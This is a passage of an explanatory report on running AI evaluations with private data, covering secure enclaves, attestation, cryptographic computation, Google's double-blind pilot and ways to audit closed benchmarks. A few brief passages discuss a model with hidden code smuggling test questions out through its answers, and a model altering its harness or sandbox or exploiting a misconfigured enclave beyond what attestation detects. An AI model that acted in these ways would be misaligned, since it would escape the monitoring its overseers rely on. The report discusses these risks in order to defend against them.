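The larger difficulty is that NIST ends up holding both the private test data and the submitted models. This arrangement suits university models, models with published weights and small companies that want an independent score. A leading developer risks far more by sending its weights to an outside computer, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving readable frontier weights in order to keep a benchmark secret. If the developer hosts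 the model instead, the questions must be sent to its servers, and the test is no longer sequestered.

### Putting both secrets in a sealed computer

Trusted hardware replaces the neutral tester with a machine that its own operator can't look into. A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a computer or part of one whose chip encrypts everything in working memory. The people who run the data centre see only scrambled data. Before anyone sends it a secret, they need proof that the enclave is real and is running the right program. The process for giving that proof is *remote attestation*, and Trask and colleagues describe how it works:

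1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key for encrypting memory. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a short code that changes if the software changes.
3. The user sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number proves that the report is new, since nobody could have signed it in advance.
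4. The user compares the hashes with those of software they have inspected. If the source code is public and always builds to exactly the same file, anyone can rebuild it and check the match.
5. Only then does the user send data, encrypted so that only that enclave can read it.

This protects one user from the data centre, but a test needs to protect two users from each other. A standard puzzle shows how. Two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each uses attestation to check that the enclave is running that program, then sends in their balance.

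*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI testing. The developer sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted questions and marking code. The enclave runs both in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the rest, and releases one overall score. It also publishes a signed record that links the score to hashes of the model and the test. A customer who later uses the model through another enclave can check that it is the audited version. This would meet one of the evaluator's needs that Bucknall and colleagues describe, because the developer couldn't secretly swap in a different model after the test.

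### Calculating with numbers nobody else can read

Cryptographic computation doesn't depend on special chips. Suppose an evaluator has the number 12 and a developer has 30, and they want the total. They agree to drop the hundreds from every result, so 148 becomes 48.

The evaluator picks a random number, 45, and sends it to the developer. The evaluator keeps 67, because 67 + 45 = 112, which becomes 12. The developer picks 81 at random and sends it to the evaluator, keeping 49, because 81 + 49 = 130, which becomes 30. Each party then adds the two numbers it holds. The evaluator gets 67 + 81 = 148, which becomes 48, and the developer gets 45 + 49 = 94. When they combine these, they get 142, which becomes 42, the correct total of 12 and 30. Every number they exchanged before the last step was random.

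Adding hidden numbers is easy because each party can do its share alone. Multiplying them requires the parties to exchange more messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications to produce one word. Rajore and colleagues used Microsoft's EzPC system, in which the developer's and evaluator's computers exchange these messages throughout the test. This keeps the questions hidden from the developer and the model's weights hidden from the evaluator.

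EzPC requires both parties to know the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. Its fastest versions also assume that neither party alters the program it has agreed to run. Rajore and colleagues point out that stricter versions do not rely on that assumption.

In the small sum, the evaluator can learn the developer's number by subtracting its own number, 12, from the total, 42. Better encryption wouldn't prevent this, because a private calculation can't hide what the result reveals about the inputs.

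### What the protection costs

Rajore and colleagues ran four models on public datasets in three ways: unprotected on a neutral machine, in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, and with EzPC. The table shows the length of each full test, calculated as their time per question multiplied by the number of questions. The size column shows how much data the parties sent to the neutral machine, most of which is the model.

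| Model | Size of model and data | Full test, unprotected | Extra time in an enclave | Full test with EzPC | Data exchanged with EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 0.4 GB | 2.5 seconds | 18% | 40 minutes | 1.4 TB |
| VGG16 (images) | 0.7 GB | 5.5 seconds | 5% | 55 minutes | 3.2 TB |
| Airavata (language) | 25.6 GB | 42 seconds | 2% | 17 hours | 76 TB |
| Llama-2-7B (language) | 25.5 GB | 4.6 minutes | 1% | 17.6 hours | 199 TB |

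Running a model in the enclave slows it very little, and large models slow proportionally less. A possible explanation, from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, is that encryption adds a small delay to each piece of work sent to the chip, which matters less when the piece is large. NVIDIA reports that its newer Blackwell chips reach up to 98% of their normal speed in protected mode. This is a best-case figure from the company that sells the chips, but it is consistent with the independent figures.

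EzPC slowed the four models by about 230 to 1,500 times. Rajore and colleagues call this tractable, and a day's wait is tolerable for a single important test of a model like Llama-2-7B. But the samples were only about 100 tokens (75 words) long. Each question to Llama-2-7B required sending nearly 39 GB of data, which takes about 13 seconds over the 24-gigabit connection they used, so the network probably accounts for most of the delay. If time and traffic grew only in proportion to length, a 10,000-token answer from the same small model would take about 20 minutes and require sending almost 4 TB. Current models are far larger and often write that much on one hard problem, so cryptographic computation isn't a realistic way to test them yet.

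Schnabl and colleagues got much worse figures for an enclave because theirs had no graphics chip. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary processor in Amazon's cloud, with 500 prompts for each of three tests. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an unprotected graphics chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12. The enclave run was therefore about 48 times as expensive. The paper gives 21.7, but that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without the enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost, and the missing graphics chip explains the rest.

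To fit the model into memory, they also had to compress it by storing its weights less precisely. The compressed version scored 51.4% on MMLU questions, compared with 58.9% for the higher-precision version. Their method can prove that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but a buyer who wants to know how well the full model performs still gets the compressed version's score.

Memory remains the main obstacle for large models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs 1,000 GB of memory, or at least 13 H100 chips with 80 GB each. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected mode couldn't combine several graphics chips. NVIDIA now supports up to eight Blackwell chips working together in that mode, and Trask and colleagues say their next goal is to use clusters of many machines.

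### Google's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In such a test, the evaluator can't see the weights and the developer can't see the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that Google had previously relied on contracts and a policy of not logging prompts. The pilot used PySyft, OpenMined's software for computing on other people's private data.

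OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial run with UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and the dataset was five rows of biology questions. Both were already public, so the trial involved no confidential material. Bucknall and colleagues also noted that the set-up revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

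The 2026 design tries to hide the code as well as the data. That makes the millionaires' solution harder to use, because it depends on both parties reading the whole program. Trask and colleagues let each party black out parts of its code, on the condition that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. Adding two tables of numbers can be on the list, for example, but opening a network connection can't. The full procedure has seven steps:

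1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its prompts and scoring code. Each sees only its own files.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but can't look inside.
3. Both parties request the signed report on the enclave's software, and both see the same hashes.
4. If their code has to fit together, each can upload a fake model or a fake test for the other to practise on.
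5. Each party uploads its real files in encrypted form. The other party can't read them.
6. Each party reads the other's code with the secret parts blacked out, along with confirmation that those parts follow the agreed list. Nothing runs until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

AVERI, a nonprofit that studies how to audit AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a set of safety tests belonging to the industry group MLCommons. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. The test ran on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and judged them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own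 prompts, which were meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, and that neither evaluator saw the weights. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure with secrets they care about. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so it does not show how safe Gemini is.

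It also leaves some large gaps in the protection, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge. Google's code for running Gemini included proprietary functions that weren't in any public library, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering, so the parties couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the agreed list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't rebuild an identical copy because the build uses private signing keys.

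Google's services also signed and checked the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to stay secure even if the cloud company is dishonest, as long as that company doesn't conspire with the chip maker. Here Google was both the cloud company and the developer that shouldn't see the prompts, and it supplied part of the proof that it couldn't see them. Google had no obvious reason to cheat on a demonstration, but a developer worried about failing a test would. In that case, the enclave should run in a cloud that belongs to neither party, and someone else should check the report.

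The pilot was easier than a test of a new flagship model would be. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model that had been on sale for more than a year, and AILuminate checks whether a model gives harmful responses, which concerns behaviour more than capability. Trask and colleagues say that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead, but they took the figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and didn't measure it themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

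### Work that could make this routine

CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, five months before Google's announcement. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will use PySyft to study tests in which the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential, for reasons that include national security. NIST gives effects on the workforce and on productivity as examples of what they might measure. NIST's announcement contains no results, and CAISI wasn't a party to Google's pilot.

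Hospitals and developers can now use MLCommons' MedPerf platform to test medical models on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026). The records are kept secret more because of privacy law than to prevent contamination, but the arrangement is the same.

Evaluators might eventually get much of this protection without any special set-up. In *private inference*, a company runs its ordinary service inside enclaves, so the machine's operator can't read customers' prompts. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI said in November that it was testing this. An evaluator could then check the attestation report and send its questions as any customer would. The evaluator would still have to confirm that the company's public code has no hidden way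 to copy prompts, and that the private service runs the same model as the ordinary one.

### What stays exposed

Results can leak secrets from an enclave. Suppose a developer hid code in its model to smuggle out test questions. A score on 200 questions has 201 possible values, which is less than 8 bits of information, or about one character of text. A list showing which answers were right has 200 bits, or 25 characters, still too short for most questions. But 200 responses of 500 words each could hold the entire test, so it matters who gets them. In AVERI's test, only the evaluator decrypted the responses, so Google couldn't have extracted questions this way. A developer can still learn from repeated scores, as it can with any hidden test.

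The evaluator also learns about the model, because it can keep the responses, and a rival company could train its own model on them. The evaluator couldn't realistically extract the weights from the responses, because 100,000 words come to less than 1 MB and even Llama-2-7B is about 25 GB.

An enclave's security depends on its chip. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks, including some that infer secrets from patterns in encrypted memory and others that make the processor read the wrong part of memory. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, and users can then reject chips that haven't installed them. A stolen signing key is a more serious problem. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that users can't tell from a valid signature whether it came from the real chip or from an attacker who had extracted its key.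 The article covers a standard from the company OPAQUE that keeps a model's weights encrypted until the receiving machine passes attestation. Evaluators could use that standard to run a developer's model on their own hardware, which would solve the problem of Google hosting its own test. But they would then have physical access to the chip that protects the weights, and few developers would accept that.

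Running the same test on several makers' chips makes the result harder to fake but the questions easier to steal. Suppose there are three types of chip, each with an independent 2% chance that its security has been broken. Faking the result on all three requires breaking all of them, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. Stealing the questions requires breaking only one, and the probability that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. For a dangerous dataset, one well-chosen chip is therefore better than three. Schnabl and colleagues describe this trade-off but give no numbers.

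Services that already use enclaves may also leak prompts. Miller describes how the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to AI hosting companies and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many such companies, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. Any leak there may have come from software around the enclave rather than the enclave itself, so a dataset's holder needs to know more than that a service runs in an enclave. The holder could also plant its own fake secrets among the test questions as canaries to help detect leaks.

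Sealing the test also prevents the developer, and everyone else except the dataset's holder, from noticing mistakes such as a wrong answer key. Rajore and colleagues propose ways to audit hidden questions but concede that auditors may still miss problems. Technical faults are harder to spot too, because the developer can't see the run.

A developer that can't read the prompts can't supervise how the evaluator uses the model. This hardly matters when the model has its normal safeguards. But an evaluator testing a version without them could ask for weapons instructions that have nothing to do with the test, and the developer would have no record of the request. Reviewing the evaluator's code wouldn't reveal such requests, because the code doesn't contain the prompts. So the developer still has to vet the evaluator, just as the dataset's holder has to vet recipients when it shares data.

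Agent tasks are the hardest to fit into an enclave. The library question from earlier would work, since it needs only a loan file and a programming tool, and both could be kept inside. If a medical research question required web searches, the agent's search terms would reveal parts of the question to the search company. The holder could store a fixed collection of web pages in the enclave, but that would make the task less realistic. A cyber test might need a whole simulated network inside the enclave. None of the experiments described here included an agent task.

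An evaluator would still need ordinary monitoring during such tests, because attestation probably would not detect a model that altered its harness or sandbox. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help to contain models, since the hash would no longer match after such a change and the machine would stop. But the kind of attestation they describe measures software as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in to a badly configured enclave could change its code after the chip had signed the hash. A model that found a similar weakness could do the same.

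## How can a result be checked when the dataset stays closed?

A private test can be free of contamination and still produce a wrong score. The answer key may contain mistakes, the marking script may reject good answers, or the items may measure something other than the ability the test is named for. Someone who sees only the score can't detect any of these problems.

Checking a score can mean rerunning the same test, repeating it with new items of the same kind, or judging whether the test measures what its holder claims, and only a rerun requires the whole dataset.

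### Rerunning, repeating and judging a test

A second evaluator can rerun the library test, on which the model solved 83 of 100 items, using the same items, answer keys, rubrics, settings and model version. A similar score is good evidence that the first evaluator ran the test as described and reported the result honestly, but no evidence that the items are any good. If the answer key wrongly gives 41 overdue books instead of 37, both evaluators will mark the right answer wrong.

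The two scores won't match exactly, because models don't give the same answer every time. Suppose the model always solves 70 of the items, never solves 10, and solves each of the other 20 about 65% of the time. It scores 83 on average, and two runs can easily differ by up to 6 points. If the first score is 83, a second score of 80 is within normal variation, but 65 means somebody made a mistake or tested a different model.

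An evaluator could instead write 100 new items to the same specification. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a guide to the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. The first is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and the second is its performance across the wider population of similar questions. With new items, the score also depends on which questions the evaluator happened to write, so the two results could differ by about 10 points by chance. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. Rerunning the original test therefore can't support a claim that one model is better at this kind of work in general.

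An outside team can repeat a test by writing new items from its design and a few sample items, without seeing the rest of the private data. A matching score is better evidence than a successful rerun of the original items, because the model can't have trained on the new items and they don't repeat mistakes in particular old ones. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since the new items may be harder. Asking their writers to match the original difficulty may not help. When NIST analysed 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

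A reviewer starts with the design to judge whether a test measures what its holder claims. The design would show that the library test covers only typed files, but the reviewer also has to read some items to find out whether a model could guess the answers without counting anything.

| Check | What the checker needs | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same test | The whole dataset, or a trusted party that has it | Faulty runs, misreported scores, the wrong model version | Bad items, leaked items |
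| Repeat it with new items | The design and a few samples | Leaked items, a lucky choice of items, some bad items | Flaws in the design, which the new items will share |
| Judge what it measures | The design, some items, and results for each item | Claims that the items don't support, common faults in the items | Faulty runs, rare bad items |

### What people found when they read the items

The best evidence for opening datasets comes from benchmarks that experts respected until close examination revealed faults. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 coding tasks, called "Verified" because people had screened them. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the whole set. The true share is probably higher than 16% but well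 below 59%, because OpenAI examined the tasks where faults were most likely.

Tests like these can also reward memorisation. Suppose the original fix for a bug added a function with a particular name, and the tests call that function, but the task description never mentions it. A model that fixes the bug but picks a different name fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes. OpenAI found leaked fixes in the same dataset, and the faulty tasks would have favoured whichever model had memorised the most fixes.

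Almost no one outside Epoch and OpenAI had access to FrontierMath. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 42% of its problems, or roughly 145. Some of the corrections may not have changed any model's score, but companies and journalists had been quoting scores from the uncorrected version for a year and a half.

These two cases support openness less clearly than they first seem. SWE-bench Verified was public, yet its faults remained for well over a year. OpenAI eventually audited it, but OpenAI is a large company whose own models were losing points to the faulty tests. Publishing a dataset lets people check it but doesn't give them the time or a reason to do so. Developers have much more reason to examine the items their models fail than to look for tests that accept wrong solutions, and an audit of often-failed tasks, like OpenAI's, is a poor way to find such tests.

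Outsiders can't check a closed dataset. In SWE-bench Pro, the tasks based on start-ups' private code are the best protected against leaks but among the hardest for outsiders to trust.

Faulty items can distort some measurements much more than they distort the average score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes an example from τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks. The researchers studied 14 models over more than 500 test runs and tested, among other things, whether agents could tell which tasks they would get right. If the answer key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, almost all the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved.

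### The argument for publishing results item by item

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should publish item-level data, meaning each question with every model's response and score. They compare current practice to reporting an exam's average mark while withholding everything that would show whether the exam was any good. Educational test makers try out their questions on a representative sample of people, check how well each one works, and revise or drop the bad ones.

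One statistic they use is *discrimination*, the correlation between models' results on one item and their scores on all the others. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a good item. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the rest of the library test, and the answer key for the question about overdue books wrongly says 41. The three weaker models mistakenly count the books due that day, so they answer 41 and get credit. The two stronger models answer 37 and fail. The item's discrimination is −0.87, so a reviewer can see that something is wrong with it without reading the question. Correcting the key changes the discrimination to +0.87.

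Jiang and colleagues calculated discrimination for 567 MMLU questions using results from 66 models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, but others had negative discrimination, meaning that models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them. The researchers repeated the analysis with 72 newer models on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version that experts had reviewed. Far fewer questions had low or negative discrimination, but some did despite the review. Checking discrimination is a good way to decide which questions to examine first, but a poor result doesn't prove that a question is faulty, especially when there are few models or many come from the same company and make the same mistakes.

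Item-level results can also show that a whole test measures the wrong thing. Part of BabiQA is supposed to test simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 of these items by which models did well on them, the three resulting groups largely corresponded to which animal was the right answer. Part of the difference between models therefore seems to come from which animal they tend to name. Neither an average score nor a description of the test as a measure of deduction would have shown this.

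Jiang and colleagues are building a repository called OpenEval to make such work easier. It has more than 225,000 items from 64 datasets and over 8 million responses and scores. They reject a 2023 proposal to encrypt test data and put it behind closed interfaces, because they think it would widen the gap between those who own closed resources and everyone else. They argue that publishing the items and results would help more researchers detect contamination.

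That reply is persuasive for ordinary tests that are already public. But detecting contamination doesn't make a test usable again, and the argument doesn't cover questions that are dangerous to publish. Its examples come from tests of general knowledge and reasoning whose questions were already public.

Much of the method would work on a private dataset, because discrimination depends only on which models got which items right. A holder could publish a grid of results with a number in place of each question. An outsider could then report that strong models do badly on item 61 and ask someone with access to check it. This wouldn't explain the BabiQA result, since the pattern only makes sense to someone who can see the answers. It also wouldn't catch an item that every model fails, because the correlation can't be calculated. A person should read those items.

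The holder can make it harder for developers to tune their models on such a grid by including only models that are already on sale and renumbering the items in each release. Developers would then struggle to match the item numbers to the questions in their logs.

### Private content with public design

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise, which they call the "North Star" for AI testing, in which the holder keeps the questions, answers and scoring thresholds private but publishes what the test is meant to measure and the studies that show it does so. They find that none of their examples fully does this. HELM publishes its design but also its questions, while SEAL keeps its questions private but publishes only part of its design.

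One proposed model is the SAT. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps current questions confidential and supervises test-takers. It also publishes detailed specifications, the reasons for testing each skill, and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different demographic groups. Outside experts review the exam, and measurement specialists monitor how individual questions perform.

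The SAT is a useful comparison, but a private AI test is harder to validate. Truong and colleagues point out that, unlike the SAT, an AI test exposes its questions to the companies that host the models. This affects the quality of the test as well as its secrecy. A test maker can try out a new question on students who will soon forget it, but trying it on commercial models exposes it to all their developers. The College Board can also compare scores with students' later college grades. The holder of a coding test could do something similar by tracking how models perform at work. For a test of weapons knowledge, the corresponding outcome is an attack, so the holder has to rely on expert judgement and controlled laboratory studies.

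The SAT's published design is one reason to trust it. Another is that people with access to the questions keep checking them, mostly in private. A dataset holder that only publishes its design would miss much of what makes the SAT trustworthy.

Even when an AI test's documents are reasonable, its items can have faults that only someone with the questions or the item-level results could find. SWE-bench Verified was accurately described as using tasks that came from real software bugs and had been screened by people, but that description couldn't have revealed its 82 faulty tasks. A reader of FrontierMath's design would have learned that expert mathematicians wrote the problems, but not that 42% of the problems needed correcting. MMLU-Pro's design included expert review, and BabiQA's items looked like deduction, but both also had faulty items.

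A test's design documents can reveal claims that the test can't support. Truong and colleagues give the example of a supposed test of general intelligence that mostly measures coding or factual recall. The documents can also reveal changes that make two scores impossible to compare. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. That is probably an improvement, but a reader who didn't know about it would compare o3's score with scores on an easier test.

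Holders may also disagree about what counts as publishing the design. Truong and colleagues write that Scale shares SEAL's methods openly, but they rate its design openness as low to moderate. They count the scoring rule as content to keep private, partly because the fixed public formula on Chatbot Arena gave developers something to optimise. ISED wants evaluators to explain exactly how they calculate a score, including the equation or code. ISED's position seems better for most tests, because a score means little without the rule behind it. The holder can still keep detailed rubrics private, since they show a developer what a good answer must contain.

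The compromise is a good minimum for what the public should receive, but someone other than the holder still has to read the dataset's items.

### A second custodian

The holder can give a complete copy of the dataset to another organisation that has no stake in the results. ISED suggests that impartial third parties, including members of the international network of government testing bodies, should keep held-out data and run tests on it. The second organisation can rerun the test on the same model and publish its own score, so readers know that the result doesn't depend on one organisation's honesty or competence.

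The custodian should build as much of its own testing set-up as it can, because rerunning the holder's code would repeat any bugs in it. It also needs to know precisely what the first evaluator did. *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and of any model that marked its answers, and recording the model version, the hosting company, the exact version of the code and all the settings. These details matter because hosting companies can run the same model with different limits on text length or store its weights at lower precision. Answers can also vary between runs even when the evaluator turns off deliberate randomness.

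A custodian has to rerun the test fairly soon, because developers change and withdraw models. It must also be free to publish a result that contradicts the original. An agency that can't release its findings, like CAISSI after June 2026, would be a poor custodian for any test that the public needs to trust.

The extra copy is another place the data could leak from, which added about 2.6 percentage points to the yearly risk of a leak in the earlier example with five other recipients. In return, the holder gets a full check on how the test was run. A rerun won't reveal a wrong answer key, though, so the custodian or another expert should also audit some of the items.

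### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can learn a lot about a dataset from a small sample. The auditor should choose the items at random, because the dataset's holder would be tempted to pick the best ones. The audit should also be blind, meaning the auditor works out each answer before seeing the key and doesn't know how any model answered. GSM1k's problems were screened in a similar way.

If a fraction *f* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* random items include no faulty ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Suppose the auditor checks 50 items and finds nothing wrong. If 6% of the dataset were faulty, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The auditor can therefore rule out fault rates above about 6% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out lower ones. In a dataset of 300 items, as many as 15 could still be faulty. (This is slightly under 6% because the sample is a sizeable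 part of the whole.)

The last two columns of the table show how likely an auditor would have been to miss the faults in the two tests above, assuming the auditor correctly judged every problem they looked at.

| Random items checked | Highest fault rate that a clean result leaves possible | Chance of finding no fault if 16.4% are faulty, as in SWE-bench Verified | Chance of finding no fault if 42% are faulty, as in FrontierMath |
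|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% | Almost zero |
| 50 | 5.8% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

Checking ten problems would almost certainly have been enough to show that FrontierMath had an issue, and checking 20 tasks would probably have been enough for SWE-bench Verified. A short audit can therefore quickly reveal that a test is badly flawed, but it is weak evidence that a test has few faults. If the auditor finds one fault in 50 items, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%.

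These figures assume that auditors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half and find none in 50 items, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 12%. Auditors could easily miss that many faults in very hard mathematics, where an expert might need days to check one problem, or in laboratory questions whose answers only a few people know.

Whether a remaining fault rate of 6% matters depends on the decision. If faulty items reject correct answers and are spread evenly through the test, a model whose true score is *p* loses about *f* × *p*, where *f* is the fault rate. At 6%, a model that should score 90% loses 5.4 points, while one that should score 30% loses 1.8. Leaks raise scores instead, and help weak models most. A loss of 5 points could reverse the ranking of two leading models. But if the rule is to add safeguards to any model that scores above 60%, the same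 loss wouldn't change the decision for a model that scores 85%.

Auditing a sample also limits exposure. The auditor of a hazardous test sees 50 items instead of 300, and the holder can use a different auditor each year.

### Publishing a hash in advance

A holder could quietly change the dataset after seeing the results, or clean up the items before an audit. It can prevent this by publishing hashes of the items, like those that identify the software in an enclave, before it tests any model. The procedure also makes the random audit harder to manipulate:

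1. The holder adds a long random string to each item, computes a hash of the two together, and publishes the numbered list of hashes with the dataset's version number.
2. The auditor then draws item numbers at random.
3. The holder gives the auditor those items and their random strings. The auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that they match the published ones.
4. The auditor solves the items without seeing the answer keys, which the holder has hashed in the same way, and then compares the answers.
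5. The auditor publishes how many items were checked, how many were faulty, and what kinds of fault they had.

The random string prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the questions. Without it, someone who suspected that a question came from a particular textbook could hash the textbook's wording and see whether the code was on the list.

A hash shows only that the items haven't changed. The items can still be wrong, and the holder may have leaked them or given them to a favoured developer. But hashes would settle some disputes that now go unresolved, such as whether two companies' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test come from the same set of questions. The holder also needs a way to fix mistakes. The network's guide recommends numbered versions that distinguish major changes from bug fixes, so a holder could correct a faulty answer key, publish the new hash under a new number,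 and report scores on both versions.

Hashing the dataset doesn't stop an evaluator from changing the analysis after seeing the results. The guide addresses this with preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their experiments and a draft report of the results before they start work on the model.

### Parallel versions and retirement

A holder that writes enough items to the same specification can make two versions of a test by assigning each item at random to version A or version B. It can then keep A and give B to another evaluator, which can check A's result without seeing A. If one version leaks, the holder still has the other. Because the split is random, the holder avoids most of the trouble that Haimes and colleagues had in matching a new set to an old one.

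Matching is harder when the holder adds new items later. NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question from all their results together. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals ability minus difficulty. An AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. If several AI models have taken both versions of the dataset, the holder can put the two sets of scores on one scale. This relies on more assumptions than a plain average, and the holder has to expose the new questions to several models first.

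The holder can eventually retire items and publish them, so that outsiders can check the wording, answer keys and past scores. Suppose a holder with 300 items retires and publishes a random 60 every year and replaces them. A public audit of those 60 that finds no faults rules out a fault rate above about 5%. After five years, the holder will have published as many items as the original set contained. Truong and colleagues recommend rotating hidden datasets to limit contamination, so a careful holder would be replacing items anyway.

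Publication comes too late to correct a decision already based on a faulty score. But a holder who knows that critics will read the items in two years has a good reason to check them now. Retired items also show developers what the remaining ones look like, which is the problem ISED raises about synthetic training data, so the holder should vary the style of the replacements. A release is much more useful if it includes the models' responses, so others can look for patterns like the one in BabiQA.

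Retirement doesn't suit items that stay hazardous, so for those the second custodian and the sample audit have to do most of the work.

### What reporting standards ask for when the data are withheld

The most detailed rules for reporting on a hidden test are in STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological evaluations that McCaslin and colleagues wrote after consulting 23 experts. They ask developers to report the number and format of the items, how the scoring works, who wrote the marking criteria, and how those people checked them. If experts mark the answers, developers should report how often the experts agree. If a model marks them, developers should report whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other automatic markers.

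When some of this is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave it out of the report, give it to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party. This is a weaker form of the second custodian, because the third party might only read the details and not rerun the test. A useful statement would go beyond calling the evaluation "appropriate" and give the version of the test, the number of items the third party read and how it chose them, any faults it found, and its own score if it ran the test.

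McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. A developer could therefore comply fully while reporting on a dataset with a 42% error rate. They also acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let others replicate a result that depends on private models, tools or evaluations.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide aimed mainly at technical staff who test models. The draft was open for comment until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University's comment, it advises evaluators to consider reporting both overall and item-level results, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for safety evaluations of agents. When they analysed transcripts from τ-bench,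 the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Publishing every transcript from a closed dataset would reveal its questions, so the holder could give the full transcripts to the second custodian and only a redacted selection to the public.

The international network's guide, finished in July 2026 according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination, but doesn't explain what evaluators should do when the items are private and they can't inspect them. The guide is mainly for people who use existing tests and doesn't cover building new ones, so it gives holders of private datasets little help with auditing them.

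The same document points to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the score reflects the model's ability and not a fault in the testing, external validity means the result holds in the real world, and reproducibility means others can get the same result. A developer could plausibly demonstrate reproducibility for a closed test by having an independent evaluator rerun it, without publishing anything.

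Checking a result is easy if the developer owns the test. If someone else owns it, the developer has to show that others can reproduce a result from data the developer may never have seen, and the code doesn't bind the organisation that holds the data. A developer that relies on SecureBio's virology questions would need SecureBio to arrange a rerun, an audit or at least a detailed statement. Holders who want companies to use their tests for this purpose could write those checks into the contract before the first model is tested.
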